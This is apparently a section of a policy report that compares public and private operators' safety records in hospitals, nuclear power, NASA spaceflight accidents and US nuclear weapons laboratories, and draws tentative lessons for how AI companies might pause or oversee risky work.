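Privatisation had worse results in hospitals than in nuclear power. *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) followed 258 American public hospitals that moved to private control between 2000 and 2018 and compared them with hospitals that stayed public. The new operators cut staff, raised prices and attracted more profitable patients. Death rates rose among patients aged 65 and over. The paper estimates that by the end of the period the privatisations were causing about 920 extra deaths and saving local governments $694 million a year, or roughly $750,000 for each extra death.

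Selection is a concern here too, because governments tended to privatise hospitals in financial trouble. The average privatised hospital had been losing 4% of its revenue. But Duggan and colleagues show that these hospitals followed the same trends as the comparison group before privatisation and diverged immediately afterwards. Their patients also changed, which makes it harder to tell how much of the increase in deaths came from worse care.

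A wider review led by Benjamin Goodair of the University of Oxford combined 13 before-and-after studies from several high-income countries. It concluded that privatisation may cut costs, but at the expense of quality, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

Comparing people sent to public or private operators largely by chance is a stronger test than studying a change of owner. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs public hospitals for former soldiers, and veterans aged 65 and over can also use private hospitals at public expense. *Is There a VA Advantage?* (Chan, Card and Taylor, 2022) studied 401,319 emergency ambulance rides between 2001 and 2014. Some ambulance companies take patients to VA hospitals more often than others do, and which company answers a call is largely luck, so the study could compare similar veterans from the same area who went to different hospitals.

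Treatment at a public VA hospital reduced deaths within 28 days by 46%, or 4.5 percentage points, and cost 21% less. The range of uncertainty for the reduction in deaths is wide, from 1.1 to 8.0 points, but all of it favours VA hospitals. An ordinary comparison showed a reduction of only 2.4 points, about half as large, probably because the veterans who usually choose VA hospitals are sicker.

Public ownership may not explain the VA's survival advantage. The VA employs its own doctors, shares electronic records between its hospitals, and is funded mainly according to patients' needs, while private hospitals mostly charge for each service. When federal reforms encouraged private hospitals to adopt electronic records and coordinate care, patients who went to their usual private hospital began to gain about 1.9 points in survival, nearly half of the VA's benefit. A private AI laboratory might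 copy some of the practices that make a good public one safer.

Private owners also differ from each other. A September 2025 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* compared 49 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 293 similar hospitals that the firms had not bought. After the purchases, deaths among emergency patients rose by 7 per 10,000 visits, or 13%, and the researchers suspected staff cuts were the cause, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Links Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions to Higher Emergency Department Mortality*. National systems also matter. *Do private hospitals outperform public hospitals regarding efficiency, accessibility, and quality*, a review of European research, found that private hospitals had lower death rates in Germany but worse results in France. Public reporting of quality may have pushed for-profit hospitals in Germany to improve.

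The environmental and hospital findings are compatible. Pollution limits and testing schedules are written rules that inspectors can check, and regulators can enforce them more easily against a private firm than against a public body. Nurse staffing and how quickly staff notice that a patient is getting worse are much harder to specify, so a private owner is free to cut back on them, as in Hart and colleagues' model. By this reasoning, a private AI company might run required tests more reliably than a public one but look less thoroughly for other dangers. This is an inference from very different industries, and no study has tested it on AI.

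### Rare accidents and first-of-a-kind projects

All of these studies depend on events that happen often enough to count. Hausman acknowledges that the most important nuclear risk, a catastrophe, cannot be measured directly, and so assumes that plants with fewer small faults are also less likely to have a catastrophe.

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, provide some support for that assumption. They analysed 99 nuclear incidents and accidents worldwide that each killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. After Chernobyl in 1986, the rate of incidents fell by about 70%. The share of incidents that became very costly did not change significantly, so large accidents probably became rarer along with small ones.

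The size of the losses is a bigger problem for routine statistics. In these data, the chance that an event costs at least S is proportional to 1/S^0.7, so accidents at least ten times as costly are only about five times as rare, and a few huge accidents account for most of the total damage. Two operators could have identical records of small faults while one was much more exposed to a disaster.

Disasters are too rare to allow a timely comparison of public and private operators. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), another statistical study of nuclear accidents, estimates 0.002 to 0.003 events per plant per year, or one every seven to ten years for a group of 50 plants. The researchers thought it too early to judge whether safety had improved since the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The two worst accidents do not show which kind of ownership is safer, since the Soviet state ran Chernobyl and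 a private company ran Fukushima.

Engineers can try to calculate the risk instead, but they may leave out how one failure sets off another. Sornette and colleagues found that the least optimistic of the standard estimates for reactors implied about one case of core damage in the history of nuclear power. There had been three to five, depending on whether Fukushima's three damaged reactors are counted separately. These numbers are too small to prove much, but the standard calculations also underestimated the frequency of accidents costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

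A first-of-a-kind project is even harder to assess statistically, because it has no earlier years to serve as a baseline and no similar project to compare it with, and its regulator may not yet know which faults to count. It may also lack the incentive that Hausman credits for safer reactors. A fault often stops a reactor from selling power, whereas an AI model that has helped someone make a pathogen can go on serving its other customers.

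## Accident investigations at NASA, from Apollo to Starliner

Some accidents are too rare to study statistically, but investigators can still reconstruct who knew of the danger, whom they told and why the work went on. NASA, the US space agency, has a long record of such inquiries, including those into the Apollo fire of 1967, the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and the failed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024. In each case private contractors built the spacecraft and NASA managers decided whether to fly it, so these were government-run projects in the sense used here. The same managers were usually responsible for both the schedule and the crew's safety.

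### The Apollo fire

The best-known warning before the fire was about the contractor's poor performance, not the risk of fire. In November 1965 Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who directed Apollo, took a team to North American Aviation, which was building the crew's command module and the second stage of the Moon rocket. Both were late and over budget. In the *Phillips Report* (1965), he told the company's president that NASA inspectors were catching many faults that the company's own inspectors had missed, and that the factory was shipping hardware with thousands of hours of work left to do. Phillips's superior, George Mueller, added in a letter published by NASA that he had "absolutely no confidence that future commitments will be met".

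Phillips wanted working hardware on time, and advised North American to employ fewer people. NASA officials later testified that the review had nothing to do with the accident, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *NASA-Spacecraft Contractor Relations* (1968). They had an interest in saying so, but the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which displays a Senate memo on the review, also sees little direct connection between the two. Still, one of the faults Phillips described recurred when North American delivered the command module that later burned without having made 113 significant engineering changes, according to the Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*.

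Other people did warn about fire. *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's own history of the spacecraft (Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, 1979), describes a September 1966 letter about fires on the ground from Hilliard Paige of General Electric to Joseph Shea, the NASA manager in charge of the spacecraft. Shea replied in December. Three weeks before the accident, NASA's medical director complained about hazardous materials in the cabin. Thomas Baron, an inspector at North American, leaked a list of bad workmanship to reporters, and the company dismissed him on 5 January 1967. Some company officials later told Congress that about half of his charges were well founded.

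On 27 January 1967 three astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, were rehearsing a launch in a sealed cabin filled with pure oxygen at higher than normal air pressure. A fire started, probably from an electrical arc. The rising pressure held the inward-opening hatch shut, and the crew died from breathing toxic gases. Nobody had classified the test as hazardous, so no fire or rescue team was standing by.

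NASA's deputy administrator set up a review board the same day. Six of its eight final members worked for NASA, and the other two came from the Air Force and the Bureau of Mines. One of the six, Max Faget, headed engineering at the Houston centre that managed the spacecraft. North American's chief Apollo engineer sat in on several meetings until someone told him he was no longer a member, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site. Reporters and members of Congress objected that NASA was investigating itself.

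The board was nevertheless severe. About 1,500 people supported its work, dismantling an almost identical spacecraft for comparison and burning a full-scale mock-up. The board called the test conditions "extremely hazardous" and found failures in design, workmanship and quality control. It looked less closely at people: its eleven findings deal mostly with hardware and procedures, and none names a manager or follows up a warning. Senator Walter Mondale, not the board, brought the Phillips review, the harshest assessment of Apollo's main contractor, to public attention. James Webb, NASA's administrator, had the clearest power to stop Apollo, but he at first denied that the review existed and had apparently never heard of it.

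The inquiry led engineers to replace the spacecraft's two-part hatch, which took a minute and a half to open, with one that the crew could open in seconds. They also removed or shielded flammable materials, protected the wiring and plumbing, and mixed nitrogen into the cabin's oxygen on the launch pad. NASA replaced Shea, and North American replaced the head of its space division and created a management post devoted solely to safety.

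### Why Apollo could afford the delay

The first crewed Apollo flight took off in October 1968, 20 months after the fire. President Kennedy had publicly promised a Moon landing before the end of 1969, and despite the delay, the programme met that deadline with five months to spare.

Slack in the schedule explains much of this. According to Brooks and colleagues, the flight schedule at the time of the fire still allowed for a landing before the end of 1968, which left about a year in reserve. The stop also applied only to crewed flights. The lunar lander was already late, and the Saturn V rocket, the computers and the simulators also needed more time, so their teams used the delay to catch up. Changes made to the lander because of the fire delayed its delivery by only three or four months.

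NASA also had political support. Leading members of Congress agreed to put off full hearings until the board had reported, and the board recommended keeping the 1969 goal while ranking safety above the date. NASA had no paying customers to lose, and its Soviet rival was in trouble. The cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when Soyuz 1 crashed in April 1967, and the Soviet moon rocket did not fly until 1969, when its first launch failed.

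*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 essay, presents the 20-month halt as a model for AI companies, arguing that the pause helped NASA succeed. The schedule evidence supports that argument. But the essay wrongly claims that NASA skipped no step in its test sequence. Apollo 8 went to the Moon before any crew had flown the lander, because the lander was late. The halt also came after three deaths, whereas Paige's earlier warning about the danger had brought only a letter in reply. An AI company with paying users and active rivals would also lack most of what made Apollo's pause bearable.

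Congress responded to the Apollo 1 fire by creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968. The panel reports to both NASA and Congress, so it can raise concerns with Congress without going through the NASA administrator. It has no authority to order NASA to stop work. Under NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, its members provide advice and make recommendations.

### Challenger: the evening before launch

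The space shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in sections. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections. Hot gas had damaged the rings on several flights, and in 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could kill a crew.

After the accident President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. It reconstructed the evening of 27 January 1986, when forecasters expected a freezing night at the launch site in Florida:

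1. Thiokol's engineers, worried about the cold, asked for a telephone conference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, and with staff at the launch site.
2. At about 8:45 p.m. Florida time, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson explained that cold rubber seals more slowly. The worst leak so far had come on the coldest launch, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching below that temperature.
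3. Marshall's managers attacked the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, pointed out that a ring had also leaked on a warm day, and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.
4. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson argued their case again. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, then said that managers had to decide, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to launch. No engineer had a vote.
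5. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Marshall asked for a signed statement. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so a vice-president in Utah did.
6. Mulloy and his superior did not tell the officials who gave final approval for the launch that the engineers had objected.

Challenger launched the next morning in 36°F (2°C) weather. A booster joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

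Hardy's remark shows that Thiokol could have vetoed the launch that evening if its managers had held to their first answer. They changed it under pressure from representatives of their largest customer. Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but Thiokol's engineers had to show that this one was unsafe, at night and with a few hours' notice. Their charts did not help their case, because they left out the flights on which the rings came back undamaged. The commission included those flights and found that only four of the 21 launches in air of 61°F (16°C) or warmer had damaged rings, while every colder launch had some damage.

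Grounding the shuttle halted American human spaceflight for 32 months, until September 1988. Engineers redesigned the joint, and NASA set up a central safety office, as the commission had recommended.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The commission had described a flawed decision on one night, but Vaughan examined the years before it. The joint's design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings. When damage appeared, engineers and managers analysed it, concluded that the seal still had a margin, and flew again. They then treated the safe return as evidence for that margin. After several rounds of this, they counted damage that would once have stopped a flight as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the managers were neither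 reckless nor corrupt, and nobody inside noticed how far the standard had moved because they were following NASA's procedures.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported that NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

The main criticism of Vaughan's theory is that it puts too little blame on the managers. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, argued that it substitutes culture for power. Boisjoly and Thompson had not accepted the deviance by January 1986. They said so, and their superiors overruled them.

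Normalisation explains why the shuttle was still flying with a known fault, and power explains what happened in the half hour off the line, so the two accounts suggest different remedies. A team that has slowly grown used to a danger needs outside reviewers who have not. When managers overrule people who see the danger clearly, those people need the authority to stop the work. An AI company that released one model after another with the same unexplained test result would risk growing used to it, even if all its staff were free to speak.

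### Columbia and the call for an independent technical authority

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and struck the left wing 82 seconds after launch. Foam had come off on most earlier flights with clear camera footage, and managers had come to see it as something to repair between flights. Engineers asked three times for military images of the wing in orbit, but managers cancelled the requests or did not pursue them. The damaged wing failed during re-entry on 1 February, killing the seven astronauts aboard.

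NASA appointed the board that investigated the Columbia accident, led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, and then loosened its control over the inquiry after members of Congress questioned whether it was independent. The board concluded that NASA's organisation had contributed as much to the accident as the foam. Managers had been working towards 19 February 2004, the target date for a major section of the International Space Station, and some had a screensaver that counted down to it. The foam problem threatened that date. Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their money, even though NASA had created a safety office after Challenger.

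The board's most important organisational recommendation was that NASA set up an independent technical authority, which would control the technical requirements and have to approve any exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. A shuttle manager who wanted to fly with a known fault would then need the consent of someone who gained nothing from an on-time launch. NASA created such an authority in 2005 and soon reorganised it to run through the directors of its field centres.

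The shuttle did not fly again until July 2005, nearly 30 months after the accident. Foam came off the tank on that flight too, and NASA waited another year before the next one.

The accident also showed how weak the advisory panel had become. The panel had the power to advise NASA before both shuttle accidents but prevented neither. All nine members resigned after criticism from the investigation board and Congress, according to Universe Today's *NASA Safety Panel Resigns*. NASA appointed nine new members under a new charter, and Congress required the panel to send it an annual report.

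### Starliner

After the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA began buying seats on privately developed spacecraft. In 2014 it gave Boeing a fixed-price contract worth $4.2 billion and SpaceX one worth $2.6 billion. NASA wanted two different vehicles so that one could fly if the other was delayed or grounded, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) explains. SpaceX's Crew Dragon has carried astronauts since 2020.

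Flight controllers declared ten thrusters failed on the first uncrewed flight of Boeing's Starliner in 2019 and three on its second in 2022. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), a letter to staff, NASA's administrator wrote that engineers often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as unexplained. NASA accepted the risk of further failures and launched astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on 5 June 2024. This looks very much like NASA's earlier acceptance of O-ring damage on the space shuttle.

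Five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the space station, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. Boeing and NASA then spent most of the summer testing thrusters on the ground and arguing over whether the capsule could bring the crew home. On 24 August NASA (2024) announced that Starliner would return without its crew. It said the uncertainty and "lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its requirements for human spaceflight, according to a copy of the statement on TechPlugged.

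Starliner landed safely in September, but another thruster failed on the way down, this time in the crew module, leaving only one to control movement about that axis. If that one had failed too, anyone on board would have died, so the safe landing doesn't show that NASA had been too cautious. Wilmore and Williams came home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025, after 286 days on a mission planned for one to two weeks.

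### Whether dissent worked better than in 1986

In 2024 NASA sided with the engineers who doubted Starliner, and cited the disagreement among experts as a reason not to fly the crew. This is the clearest difference from Challenger in 1986, when managers treated such disagreement as something to settle before launch. The Starliner dispute also reached the top of the agency, whereas Mulloy had kept the Challenger dispute below the officials who approved the launch. NASA's rules now let engineering, safety and medical officials object without going through the programme's managers.

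The experience was still miserable for many of those involved. An independent team interviewed 66 people, and The Space Review's *We failed them* summarises their accounts. Interviewees described shouting in meetings, and some managers at NASA and Boeing who seemed to be lobbying for the capsule rather than analysing it. One person compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt that they had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe, the same reversal that Thiokol's engineers faced.

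Dissent also had an effect only after the launch, and nobody with the authority to stop the flight used it while the crew were still on the ground. For 41 months of the five years before the launch, the planned date was less than six months away, and it kept slipping. Isaacman reports a common belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner flew.

The Starliner inquiry followed the Apollo pattern on a smaller scale. The managers of NASA's commercial crew programme first investigated themselves. NASA did not declare a mishap, partly out of concern for the programme's reputation, although the cost was about a hundred times the $2 million threshold for the most serious category. Susan Helms, who chairs the safety panel, said that a declaration guarantees investigators from outside the teams involved, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident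 more seriously*. NASA appointed an independent team in February 2025, and a year later published the results and reclassified the flight. The team identified three root causes: NASA's hands-off contract, Boeing's poor systems engineering, and a culture in the crew programme that put the success of its suppliers above technical rigour.

Isaacman's letter is unusually frank, but he took office after the events and blamed earlier leaders. He had also flown twice on Crew Dragon as a private astronaut. However, the independent team finished its work a month before he took over, so its findings do not depend on him.

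NASA now plans to fly Starliner without a crew in January 2027 and with one in mid-2028, according to *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026). If it keeps to that schedule, the gap between Starliner's crewed flights will be about four years, far longer than any of the earlier stand-downs.

### What the second supplier contributed

NASA can tolerate a four-year wait because another spacecraft, SpaceX's Crew Dragon, is flying. After Challenger, grounding the shuttle meant grounding every American astronaut. In 2024 NASA could distrust Starliner and still bring its crew home and staff the station. Nobody can know whether it would have made the same decision without Crew Dragon, but the pressure to trust Starliner would certainly have been stronger. NASA could also turn to another supplier. It cut Boeing's firm order from six operational flights to four and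 moved to buy six more from SpaceX, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

But wanting two suppliers also helped cause the problem. NASA itself concluded that this goal had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Managers who wanted a second spacecraft had a reason to be lenient with the weaker one. NASA could stop easily because it had another supplier that already worked, but its ambition to keep a second one made stopping harder. NASA officials still argue for Starliner, partly because SpaceX plans to retire Crew Dragon in the 2030s, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026). A government that used AI models from several companies could withdraw a dangerous one in the same way, unless it had committed to keeping that model's developer in business.

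| | Apollo fire, 1967 | Challenger, 1986 | Columbia, 2003 | Starliner, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the concern | A supplier, NASA's medical director, a company inspector | Contractor's engineers | NASA and contractor engineers | Engineers at NASA |
| Who had the power to stop | NASA managers | Thiokol's managers and NASA's launch officials | Shuttle managers | NASA's leaders |
| Did they answer for the schedule? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but others outside the programme could object |
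| What happened to the work | Delayed and redesigned | Delayed and redesigned | Delayed and redesigned | Crew moved to another craft; capsule delayed and redesigned |
| What forced the outcome | Three deaths | Seven deaths | Seven deaths | Failures in flight, expert disagreement and a spare spacecraft |
| Time until the next crewed flight | 20 months | 32 months | Nearly 30 months | About four years, if plans hold |

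### What accident reports can and cannot show

Accident reports are most useful for reconstructing the chain of decisions. No statistic could reveal that Thiokol's managers changed their minds in half an hour, or that Webb had never heard of the Phillips review. The quality of a report depends on who writes it. NASA's internal board in 1967 explained the fire well but said little about management, while the outside commission of 1986 and the more independent board of 2003 traced how warnings had been lost. These few cases show only a tendency, but they suggest that an AI company could be trusted to find the technical fault in its own model and might still miss why nobody acted on it.

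Investigators also know the outcome. Paige's letter stands out because there was a fire. Apollo's managers received many letters about many hazards, most of which never hurt anyone. A reader who sees only the warnings that came true will overestimate how easy they were to pick out.

The largest gap in these investigations is the lack of attention to cases where NASA stopped flights to fix a problem. In June 2002, seven months before Columbia's last launch, inspectors found small cracks in the metal liners of a shuttle's fuel lines. NASA grounded all its shuttles for about four months and repaired them. No commission examined why managers listened that time, yet did not act on the danger from foam soon afterward, when much the same managers were under the same pressure to finish the space station. Comparing those two decisions would show more about when safety concerns prevail than another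 inquiry into the foam alone.

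## The safety record of the US nuclear weapons laboratories

The laboratories and factories that make American nuclear weapons worked in secret for more than forty years, so the evidence on their safety comes mostly from archives, audits and inspection reports. The Challenger accident, by contrast, happened on live television, and an outside commission could call witnesses and demand records. The government owned the weapons sites and bought everything they made, and for most of that time it alone judged whether the work was safe.

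### Whether a bomb could burn the air

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a few theorists in Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse the nitrogen nuclei in the surrounding air. If fusion released heat faster than the air lost it, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe checked Teller's figures and soon concluded that Teller had underestimated the heat losses. Oppenheimer still went to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton about the concern, and Compton later recalled setting a three-in-a-million limit on the risk. Bethe rejected that account and wrote in 1976 that ignition was impossible, not just improbable.

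The calculation compares the heat gained from fusion with the energy lost to radiation. Nuclei fuse when they collide, and fast electrons radiate energy when they pass close to nuclei, so both rates grow with the square of the air's density. Density therefore cancels out, and the result depends on temperature. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report, LA-602. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen fuses very easily, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest near 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. That temperature was far beyond the reach of the bombs then under consideration.

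LA-602 is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first nuclear test. It still recommends further work, because the argument was complicated and nobody had good measurements of the nitrogen reaction.

This was a good internal review. The person who raised the danger helped work out the answer, a sceptic checked it, and the answer was right. But every reviewer belonged to the project. The people who could have called off the test, Oppenheimer and General Groves, were also responsible for its date, which Groves wanted to coincide with President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam. If the reviewers had all made the same mistake, no outsider could have corrected it, because the question was secret.

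### Two deaths from the same plutonium core

The laboratory was less careful with a more ordinary danger, criticality, the state in which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. Enough plutonium in one place becomes critical, and surrounding the metal with material that reflects neutrons back into it lowers the amount needed. Los Alamos physicists measured how close a core was to criticality by adding reflectors by hand.

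On 21 August 1945, a week after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working at night with only a security guard nearby. He dropped a tungsten carbide brick onto a core and, before he could take the stack apart, received a dose of radiation that killed him 25 days later. The laboratory then required at least two people and audible radiation alarms for such experiments, but still allowed them to be done by hand.

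On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was showing colleagues how to lower a beryllium shell over the same core. He held the shell open with a screwdriver, against procedure. Enrico Fermi had reportedly told him that he would be dead within a year if he kept doing this. The screwdriver slipped and the core went critical. Slotin knocked the shell away, which probably saved the seven other people in the room, but he died nine days later.

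Los Alamos then ended hands-on critical assembly, and operators ran the experiments by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away. The change was substantial, but it came only after two deaths, neither of which could be blamed on the war. It also covered only critical assembly work, and in 1958 a criticality in a tank of plutonium solution killed another Los Alamos worker, Cecil Kelley.

### An agency that judged its own work

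The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the bomb programme from the Army in January 1947. Congress set up a joint committee with access to classified information, but its members became some of the programme's strongest supporters. In 1954 Congress made the commission responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety.

The Atomic Energy Commission used secrecy to protect itself as well as its weapons. In April 1947 one of its officials ordered staff to withhold documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". In December 1949 the Hanford site in Washington state deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium production. People living downwind, their doctors and their state government could not object to the risk because they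 did not know about it. Residents learned of the release in 1986.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors, whose accidents are part of private industry's safety record. Unlike its predecessor, it did not also promote nuclear power. The weapons sites went to a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, and they continued to regulate themselves.

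The first effective outside check came from environmental law. In 1984 a federal court ruled that the hazardous waste law applied to a weapons plant in Tennessee, rejecting the department's claim that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it. Inspectors and prosecutors could then act on chemical waste at the sites, although the department still regulated its own plutonium.

On 6 June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. They got in by arranging a meeting about a supposed terrorist threat. Rockwell International, the company that ran the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals, although members of the grand jury wanted them to. The Energy Secretary, James Watkins, suspended plutonium work at Rocky Flats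 in late 1989 to correct safety problems, and the plant never made another pit. The shutdown probably became permanent because by 1992 the Cold War was over and President Bush had cancelled the warhead that the plant was supposed to supply.

### A board that can recommend but not order

Congress had already created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation by an Energy Department official, quotes the law, which has the board advise the Energy Secretary in the Secretary's role as "operator and regulator" of the sites. The department therefore still regulates itself, but with an independent adviser. The board has up to five members and a technical staff, including inspectors stationed at the main sites.

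The department does not have to follow the board's recommendations, according to ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication, but the Secretary must publicly accept or reject them. This gives the board some leverage over officials who would rather not defend a refusal before Congress. In 2009 the board warned that an earthquake and fire at the Los Alamos plutonium building could expose the public to more than a hundred times the department's guideline dose. The department accepted the recommendation and strengthened the building over several years while work inside continued. However, it rejected a 2019 recommendation on protecting workers from radioactive tritium at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

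### The 2004 stand-down

On 16 July 2004 Pete Nanos, the director of Los Alamos and a retired vice-admiral, suspended all work there except activities he designated as critical. He had first consulted the University of California, still the laboratory's contractor, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for weapons. The account that follows comes mainly from *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress.

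Two classified computer disks went missing on 7 July. On 14 July a laser partly blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said that employees had ignored procedures and attempted a cover-up in both cases. Managers also pointed to a rise in reportable safety, security and environmental incidents, from 81 in fiscal year 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004.

Managers sorted 384 activities by risk:

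| Risk level | Activities | Examples | When nearly all had resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Office and unclassified computer work | Mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | November 2004 |
| High | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified disks | February 2005 |

A team had to assess itself, satisfy a review board and get approval from both the director and NNSA's local manager before restarting moderate and high-risk work. The reviews identified about 3,500 safety and security concerns, 430 of which had to be fixed before work could resume. The stand-down officially ended on 27 May 2005, more than ten months after it began. Some mission-critical work, including explosive tests, had continued throughout under special supervision.

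The laboratory put the cost at $121 million, while NNSA, using a different accounting method, put it at no more than $370 million. For example, if a unit's staff cost $10,000 a day and the unit could do only the low-risk 40% of its work, the laboratory counted $6,000 as that day's cost. NNSA counted the full $10,000 until every activity had resumed, and it also added a share of the laboratory's overheads. GAO found neither figure accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how employees spent their time.

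The government paid nearly all of the cost of the Los Alamos stand-down. The contract allowed stand-downs for serious safety and security problems, and NNSA moved to withhold only $14.3 million, between 4% and 12% of the cost depending on the estimate. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses Say* records that the committee's chairman, Joe Barton, supported the stand-down but objected to taxpayers paying for the failings of the university that ran the laboratory. However, this arrangement also made the stand-down affordable for the university, whereas an AI company would have to pay for such a pause itself.

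Many scientists at Los Alamos thought that Nanos had overreacted. One of them, Brad Lee Holian, argued in *Physics Today* that the laboratory's accident record was comparable to those of similar laboratories. The statistics that managers cited were weak evidence, because if incidents happen independently, a difference as large as that between 81 and 98 would arise by chance roughly one time in five. SecurityInfoWatch reported that an investigation had concluded the missing disks never existed.

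But the student's injury was real, and so were the hazards the reviews found. Only one major weapons delivery date changed, and almost all programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, according to their managers. Some caught up by giving scientists less time to analyse tests. GAO was less sure that the stand-down had changed attitudes. In June 2005 two employees inhaled acid fumes, and one did not report it for seven weeks despite going to hospital.

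### The 2013 pause at the plutonium facility

PF-4, the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, took over pit-making after Rocky Flats closed. In August 2011, technicians there lined up eight plutonium rods for a photograph, placing them closer together than the safety limits allowed. Several of the laboratory's criticality specialists later left, some frustrated with their managers, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation. The safety board and NNSA's own experts had been criticising the criticality programme for years.

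On 27 June 2013 the director of Los Alamos, Charles McMillan, paused most plutonium work in the building. There had been no accident, but reviews had found errors in the limits and procedures meant to prevent one, and the laboratory had too few specialists to correct them quickly. Work resumed in stages over roughly three years, with the riskiest operations taking longest. The laboratory kept its staff employed, so the pause mainly delayed work, and its cost is harder to estimate than that of the 2004 stand-down. After completing certified pits in 2011, Los Alamos did not certify another until 2024, although changing plans for the arsenal also contributed to that gap.

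The pause came almost two years after the photograph and long after the first warnings, which is a more serious criticism than the delay that supporters of the weapons programme complained about. It also covered only one building. In February 2014 a drum of waste from another part of Los Alamos burst at an underground repository in New Mexico, because workers had packed it with an organic absorbent that reacted with the contents. The repository closed for nearly three years.

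| | Core experiments, 1945–46 | Rocky Flats, 1989 | Los Alamos, 2004 | PF-4, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the concern | Colleagues, informally | Plant workers, FBI, environmental agency | The laboratory's managers | The safety board, NNSA experts, laboratory specialists |
| Who had the power to stop | Laboratory managers | The Energy Secretary | The director, with NNSA's agreement | The director |
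| Did they answer for the schedule? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What happened to the work | Redirected to remote control | Stopped | Delayed ten months | Delayed about three years |
| What forced the outcome | Two deaths | A criminal investigation, then the end of the Cold War | An injury and an apparent security breach | Inspection findings and a staff shortage |

Of these cases, only the PF-4 pause did not follow an injury or a criminal investigation. The board could not order the pause, but its inspectors had documented the problem, and a director who ignored them would have had trouble explaining any later accident. Government ownership made stopping affordable in both Los Alamos cases, but it did not prompt either decision, and it had allowed both problems to build up for years.

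### Naval Reactors

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, known as Naval Reactors, is government-owned and depends on the same kind of contractors as the weapons laboratories. By its own count, its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Government ownership alone cannot explain this record, because a 1961 accident at an experimental Army reactor in Idaho killed its three operators after one of them pulled a control rod too far by hand.

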